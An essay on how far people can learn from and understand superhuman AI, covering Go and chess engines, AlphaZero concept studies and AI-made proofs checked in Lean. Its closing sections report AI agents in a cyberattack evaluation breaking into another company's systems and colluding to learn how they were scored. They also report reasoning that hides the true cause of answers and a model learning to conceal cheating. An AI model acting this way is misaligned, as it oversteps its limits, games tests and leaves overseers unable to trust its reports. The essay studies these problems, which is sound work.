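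AlphaGo won the match 4–1. In the game it lost, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's with his 78th move. AlphaGo had given that move about 1 chance in 10,000 too, and it replied badly. The stronger player had failed to predict the weaker one at a decisive point in the game.

### How human Go changed

Professional Go players learned enough from AlphaGo to improve their own play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move KataGo preferred. The smaller the gap, the better the human move scored.

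The quality of human Go play had changed little for decades, but it improved after AlphaGo appeared. Professionals also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. According to a news report on the study, included in the forum thread *AI makes humans better*, 62% of games showed innovative strategies in 2016 and 88% did in 2018.

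In *Unleashing human potential*, an article for his university, Shin credits the programs with prompting players to break away from tradition. He may well be right, but the data don't prove it. A move counts as new if no professional has played it in that position before, even if the player learned it from a program. It's also unsurprising that people who train with programs get better ratings from another program, and KataGo's ratings are fallible, as its trouble with rings of stones shows. Still, KataGo beats every human at normal Go, so players who have moved closer to its choices have probably improved.

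The important question is whether players understand more or have just memorized more. Choi and colleagues, whose research Wladawsky-Berger (2022) discusses on his blog, provide some evidence. They compared 750,990 moves by 1,242 professional Go players before and after strong programs became publicly available. Afterward, players made fewer errors, and their worst mistake in each game was smaller. They improved most early in the game, and younger players improved more than older ones.

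We would expect players' early moves to improve if they were memorizing, because openings repeat and later positions rarely do. We would also expect this if the programs had taught them new principles, because players have the least to calculate in the opening and rely most on general ideas there. Testing players on unfamiliar positions could distinguish between the two explanations.

Players do understand the reason for at least one change in the opening. Teachers used to warn against invading a corner very early, because the invader gets a little territory while the opponent builds a wall facing the center. Strong programs invaded early anyway, and professionals who studied their games noticed that the programs often left out an exchange of moves near the edge that human players had always included. Without that exchange, the wall has weak points and the invader is free to play elsewhere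 sooner. Knowing this lets a player judge whether a particular wall is worth much, which she couldn't do if she had only copied the moves.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Go professionals worked out the reasons for the programs' moves themselves by studying their games. Researchers at DeepMind have tried to extract concepts from inside the program AlphaZero and teach them to people directly. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and learned by playing millions of games against itself.

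In an earlier study, reported by The Decoder, researchers looked for familiar chess ideas in AlphaZero's neural network. Using about 100,000 human games, they compared the network's activations, the numbers it produces as it processes a position, with values for ideas such as king safety and material advantage. They found that AlphaZero first learned what the pieces were worth, then quickly learned a lot about basic openings and kept refining that knowledge for much longer.

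This partly supports Minsky, who expected aliens to have many of our ideas because those ideas are useful and have few alternatives. AlphaZero trained without human games and still learned the value of a rook. But this method can only find ideas that the researchers already have.

To find ideas that people don't have, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, started from AlphaZero's own preferences. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. Then they searched for a set of weights, *v*, that gave a higher total to the activations in the chosen line:

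*v* · *z*(chosen) > *v* · *z*(rejected).

Here *z* stands for the activations, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The researchers looked for weights that were mostly zero, so that each candidate concept depended on only a few activations. For instance, if AlphaZero gave up material in all the chosen lines to restrict the enemy's pieces, the weights might represent that strategy.

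A candidate concept found in this way could easily be meaningless, so the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from it. They picked a version that didn't yet choose the right moves in positions where the concept was strongly present, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. A concept passed if the earlier version then agreed with the later one more often than it did after training on unrelated positions. The great majority of candidates failed.

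They also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they compared the patterns in the activations from AlphaZero's games with those from human games. They counted a concept as new if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the same number of human ones.

Four grandmasters then took part in a test. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the ideas to them in words, so they had to work out what the solutions had in common.

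All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set. If nothing had changed and each was equally likely to do better or worse, the chance that all four would improve is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16.

That's suggestive, but many experimenters would want stronger evidence. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

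The study also had no control group. The grandmasters might have learned the particular ideas, or only that the answers in this test were usually odd, which would make them look harder at moves other than the obvious one. To rule this out, the researchers could have shown some players AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and tested them on another. They could also have given half the players the two sets of positions in the opposite order, in case the second set was easier.

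The researchers discarded the concepts they couldn't teach to the student program, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. It also doesn't show that the discarded concepts are beyond us, since no person tried to learn them and some may not have been ideas.

Despite these doubts, the result counts against the view that humans cannot understand superhuman play. If the four really learned the concepts, they did so from a few dozen positions, without any explanation. But they were among the best players ever, and a beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same positions.

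### A reason for a move that had none

Experts who study a surprising move by a strong machine usually assume there's a reason for it. But Deep Blue made a move for no reason at the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, a game Kasparov won.

In an interview with Foo (2014) in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team described a game the machine was losing to Kasparov. It had found a move that would have made the game last as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a very bad one. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out why. They reportedly concluded that Deep Blue had seen that the better-looking move led to a forced mate more than twenty moves later. According to Campbell, a bug had made the machine play a random move.

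Some readers of the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* doubted this, and one asked who would program a chess engine to choose a random move. But Campbell, unlike them, was there, and a bug may make a program do things that nobody programmed it to do. He says Deep Blue hadn't chosen the move for its merits, whether or not the move was strictly random.

It's less clear whether the move affected the match. As Boyd (2015) recounts, the statistician Nate Silver has argued that Kasparov took it as a sign of "superior intelligence" and lost confidence. Campbell had a similar theory about the second game, that Kasparov resigned a drawn position because he couldn't believe such a machine would have allowed a draw. Kasparov replied through his aide, Mig Greengard, that this was ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him. Greengard thought the damage came in the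 second game, when Deep Blue ignored a trap and played a much better move.

Whatever Kasparov believed, his team's explanation shows how easy it is to find a deep reason for a stupid move if you already think the player is deep. The team could also have tested the explanation against the next game, where Deep Blue overlooked a draw by repeated checks that a machine that routinely saw mates twenty moves away shouldn't have missed.

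Experts also supplied reasons for AlphaGo's move 37, but DeepMind had records showing that AlphaGo chose the move after searching ahead. Anyone with the program could also set up the position again to see whether it made the same choice and what happened when it had to play something else. Kasparov's team could not do this with Deep Blue. If they could have, they might have found the bug instead of supplying a reason for the move.

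### Known goals and fixed rules

Games are an unusually easy place to learn from a smarter agent, because everyone knows what the agent is trying to do. Even there, a small mistake about the goal can mislead people. AlphaGo had learned to maximize its chance of winning, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. Towards the end of games it was winning, it often made moves that gave away points, and it would give up ten points to make a win slightly safer. These moves looked like errors to players who took a large lead as a sign of good play.

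AlphaGo's designers could explain this at once because they had chosen its goal. An observer who didn't know the goal would have had to infer both the goal and AlphaGo's skill from the same moves. She could have concluded that it was bad at endgames, that it was following a plan too deep for her to understand, or that points didn't matter to its goal.

The mate in 549 moves is a win only if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Otherwise, Black can get a draw. Chess players can settle whether the mate counts as a win by saying which rules they are using. But if a machine recommended a tax policy, people would disagree about what counted as success, and they couldn't run the same year again with a different tax to compare the results.

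Chess students can test a program's advice by playing against it. If a beginner doesn't see why she shouldn't take a bishop, she can take it and see how the program replies. She can then go back and try other moves as often as she likes, and losing does her no harm. This may be the main reason people have learned so much from engines that give almost no explanation.

The engines also had nothing to gain by misleading the grandmasters who studied them. AlphaZero, for example, could only choose chess moves. An agent with goals in the wider world might achieve them more easily if people believed a false explanation of its plans, so people couldn't safely assume that it would follow the plans it showed them.

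## How far people understand the proofs and actions of recent AI systems

Mathematicians can test a machine's proof by checking each step, much as chess players can test a machine's advice by playing it out. In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and mathematicians could sometimes confirm that a proof was correct long before they could explain why it worked. Actions are harder to check than proofs, and similar systems also did things their makers hadn't foreseen.

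### Two older computer proofs

In the 1930s the American mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to produce the whole of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the rules say that the order and grouping of statements joined by "or" make no difference. The third is

not(not(*x* or *y*) or not(*x* or not *y*)) = *x*.

This rule is easy to check, because *x* and *y* can each only be true or false, which leaves four cases. It's much harder to show that every other rule follows from these three. Mathematicians failed for about sixty years, until William McCune's program EQP found a proof in 1996 after searching for about eight days.

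EQP's proof was short enough for a person to check, but its long strings of nested "nots" were hard to understand. The mathematician Louis Kauffman redrew the strings as boxes inside boxes and worked through them until he could explain the argument to other people. McCune hadn't designed EQP to produce proofs for human readers, but people could understand this one after Kauffman's work.

Nobody has managed the same with a proof that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced by computer in 2016. They asked whether you can color each whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (since 3² + 4² = 5²), is all one color. You can do it for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to color the numbers up to 7,825, so the researchers used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce these to about a trillion cases, which a supercomputer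 checked in two days.

The proof took up 200 terabytes. At 2,000 characters a page, someone who read 300 pages a day would need about 900,000 years to finish it. Another program checked it, so we know the answer, but nobody can say what is special about 7,825. There may be a short explanation that nobody has found, or there may be nothing to understand beyond the cases themselves, as may be true of the longest chess endings.

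### The Navier–Stokes proof

The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) has so far turned out more like McCune's. It concerns the equations that engineers use to describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether, according to these equations, a smooth flow can break down. In the notation of *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), a paper that followed up OpenAI's result, the main equation is

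∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*π* = *f*.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *π* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (how thick it is), and *f* is an outside force, such as stirring. OpenAI's manuscript claims that for any viscosity there is a smooth force that leads to a breakdown in finite time. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes the breakdown as a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

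Part of the method is simple. You choose the flow first, put it into the left-hand side of the equation, and call the result the force. But the problem allows only a smooth force, and when the speed goes to infinity, the force usually does too. So you have to find a flow in which the terms that grow without limit cancel.

The manuscript is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans", but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

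The rewriting began that same month. Lei and Ren (2026) try to make the first half of the argument readable in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. They build a flow that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks, and show that this leaves an unwanted term in the equation. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November and deals with the rapid pulses that cancel that term. Lei and Ren claim no original contribution, but they added their own simplified model to explain how the core of the flow works.

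Other mathematicians have started to reuse the proof. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions* lists properties of OpenAI's flow and studies what other flows with those properties can do when the force is analytic. An analytic function that is zero throughout one region must be zero everywhere. OpenAI's force is zero outside a limited region, so it isn't analytic, and the manuscript doesn't settle the analytic case. Applying the ideas to a new case is some evidence that the mathematicians understand them, but it isn't conclusive, because they could take a property from the manuscript without knowing why it holds.

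Mathematicians also disagree about how much OpenAI solved. According to Scientific American, the proof settles the prize problem as written, but its method requires an outside force, and many experts had imagined a fluid without one. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown without an outside force. People could read the paper, but it wasn't yet complete.

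### Which proof did the computer check?

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof as a written manuscript and in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments with a checker that rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones. Mathematicians' confidence in the result came largely from Lean. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

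Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that Lean had not checked the argument in the manuscript, though a reader would naturally assume it had. They begin with a much easier example, the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this, which wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, that gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which was a sound proof of the claim but not the proof they had given ChatGPT.

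In OpenAI's case, one step of the manuscript bounds how sharply a certain function can vary. According to the manuscript, bounding the function's first *m* derivatives requires information about *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest step in the Lean version needs *m* + 5, because it adds up a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and his colleagues don't claim the manuscript is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

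Someone can therefore be sure that the theorem is true while learning from an argument that nobody has checked. Knowing the conclusion may even make a mistake harder to spot, because a mathematician may too easily accept the steps that lead to it.

### Sixty years of reading

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups.

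Within a day the company had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that a company representative said about half the results had been published without full verification.

Some experts gave up on reading the proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who was pleased to find one of his favorite problems among those solved. When the colleague tried to read the paper, he found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". The set theorist Asaf Karagila (2026), unimpressed by a paper in his own field, wrote on his blog that he hadn't read the accompanying Lean proof and didn't intend to. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine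 that a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with help from Anthropic's model Claude, was "so poorly written".

These complaints are mostly about the writing and don't show that people can't understand the ideas. But good writing and careful reading both take time. The model took about three hours of heavy computing per result on average. If a specialist needed a month to understand each paper, the whole collection would take sixty years of work.

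Mathematicians also can't study proofs that companies withhold. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in the strict sense that mathematicians require. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Everyone else lacks access to it, as Kasparov lacked access to Deep Blue's printouts when he wanted them.

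### Seventeen million lines

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The Riemann Hypothesis implies that this error never gets much larger than the square root of the number you have counted up to, which for a million is 1,000. In Riemann's own version, the hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and most mathematicians came to believe it without being able to prove it.

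On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper. His explanation was that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Alpöge chose the general approach by working from a simpler problem that he understood. The argument involves repeating a transformation many times, and Claude suggested how many. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. He added in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

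Mathematicians could still check the proof. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI. They were whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean community answered all four within a day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's central checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on his university's computers and found no errors.

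Maynard said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. But hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and he also said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes an argument over whether Alpöge should have published. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing the proof to a volume he had found in a library of every possible book, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

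On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein checked this version too and again found no errors. So most of the original length did not come from the difficulty of the ideas. Alpöge had said that the original code was "full of garbage", and he expected somebody to find a much simpler proof.

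Sernau's group also released an edition for people to read, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact edition. Programmers can shorten a proof by leaving out details a computer doesn't need, but a human reader may need those details. The length of a machine's proof is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to understand.

Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. By 22 November it had 265 pages and reduced the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but it didn't yet prove any of them. A reader could use it to see how the argument fits together but would still have to rely on Lean for the hardest parts.

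Philosophers don't agree on whether the reader of Rubinstein's guide would understand the proof. An essay in Boston Review mentions several recent accounts of understanding. On one, understanding a proof means being able to reconstruct the plan behind it, and on another it means having the abilities needed to carry out reasoning of that kind. The reader might be able to reconstruct the plan long before she has those abilities, which a transfer test checks for.

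AI can also help people read human proofs faster. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

### What the agents did in July

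No tool can check the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. People who want to understand what an agent did have to work it out from records.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI hadn't foreseen the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, and didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

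METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, and that they were less interested in stealing the answers.

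The attack was unpredictable but seems to have been intelligible. The agents' aim, as METR describes it, is much easier to grasp than the Riemann proof, since anyone who has sat an exam knows why it helps to find out how the examiner gives marks. People worked out the aim within about six weeks, but that might have been too long if the agents had been doing something more harmful. Someone who read 300 of their messages and files a day would need almost eight months to read them all, so a six-week investigation has to rely on samples, summaries or help from other machines.

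METR's conclusion about what happened is also more certain than its conclusion about why. Records can show which agent sent a message and when. Motives are harder to establish, because an agent that wants to understand the scoring will do many of the same things as one that wants the answers. The 700 agents also may not all have had the same motive.

Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment. They could fully explain the scoring to some agents without giving them the answers, and give other agents only the answers. If METR is right, the agents who know how the scoring works should mostly stop trying to break out, while the others should keep trying. That result would be much stronger evidence for the explanation than its fit with the events of one July weekend.

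### Reasoning that leaves things out

An investigation of this kind depends heavily on what agents write. Recent models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but this reasoning doesn't always show why they did what they did.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models often picked (A) even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning justified (A) on other grounds and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

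Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 for the paper "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think". They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was (C), and looked for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Someone who read only the written reasoning would usually have missed the cause of the answer.

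People, too, often fail to notice what has influenced them, as Fischhoff's students did. The written reasoning is still useful, because an agent may need to write down its plan for a long task, and it is harder for the agent to leave out something it needs to have written down.

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less informative. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In September 2026, the company reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than before, meaning that it is less useful for telling what the model is doing. If this trend continues, evaluators such as METR may learn less from the same number of records.

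### Looking inside

Researchers have also tried to understand models by examining their internal workings. A language model is a neural network, and a person can't learn much from a complete list of its multiplications and additions. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for larger patterns in the calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a stand-in that was easier to interpret, then traced how the patterns affected one another.

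One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59. The model gets 95, and when asked how, it describes the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. But the researchers found that one part of the calculation inside the network estimated the total, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model combined the two to get 95. It had presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and to do addition in some other way.

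Anthropic's researchers could also test what they found. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, they saw signs that it had picked the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

The researchers said the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. A person could take several hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words. At that rate, nobody could have gone through the thoughts of 700 agents over three days. The researchers also couldn't be sure that the stand-in worked the same way as the parts of the network it replaced.

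These are limits of time and method, and researchers may reduce them. Researchers haven't found a pattern that they could prove is important but that no one could ever understand. They might not recognize one if they found it, because a pattern that makes no sense to anyone looks much like noise.

### Explanations that have to predict

Researchers can test a model's explanations by checking whether people who have read them can predict what the model will do next. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in 2023, in "Do Models Explain Themselves?". Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled her, even though the answer about eagles was right.

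Chen and colleagues found that explanations from the best models of the time often misled people in this way. They also found that explanations people rated as more convincing were no more useful for predicting the model's answers. People's sense that they understand a model is therefore weak evidence that they do.

"A Positive Case for Faithfulness" (2026), by Harry Mayne and colleagues, found better results with newer models. A model's explanation of its own answer helped an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. It helped more than an explanation by a different model, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. A minority of the explanations were still badly misleading.

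A model can pass a test like this with a false explanation. Someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will still predict its answers to other sums correctly, because carrying and the method Claude actually uses both give the right total. She would discover her mistake only if the model made errors that people who carry don't usually make. For most purposes the mistake doesn't matter, because she only wants to know whether she can trust the total.

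It matters more when an agent has a reason to mislead her. An agent that knew about the test could explain itself accurately in every case she was likely to check, and give its one false explanation in a case she couldn't repeat. Testing a larger number of ordinary cases wouldn't expose the deception. She would need evidence from outside the agent's account, such as a reading of its internal workings or a record of what it did when it had no reason to think anyone was watching.
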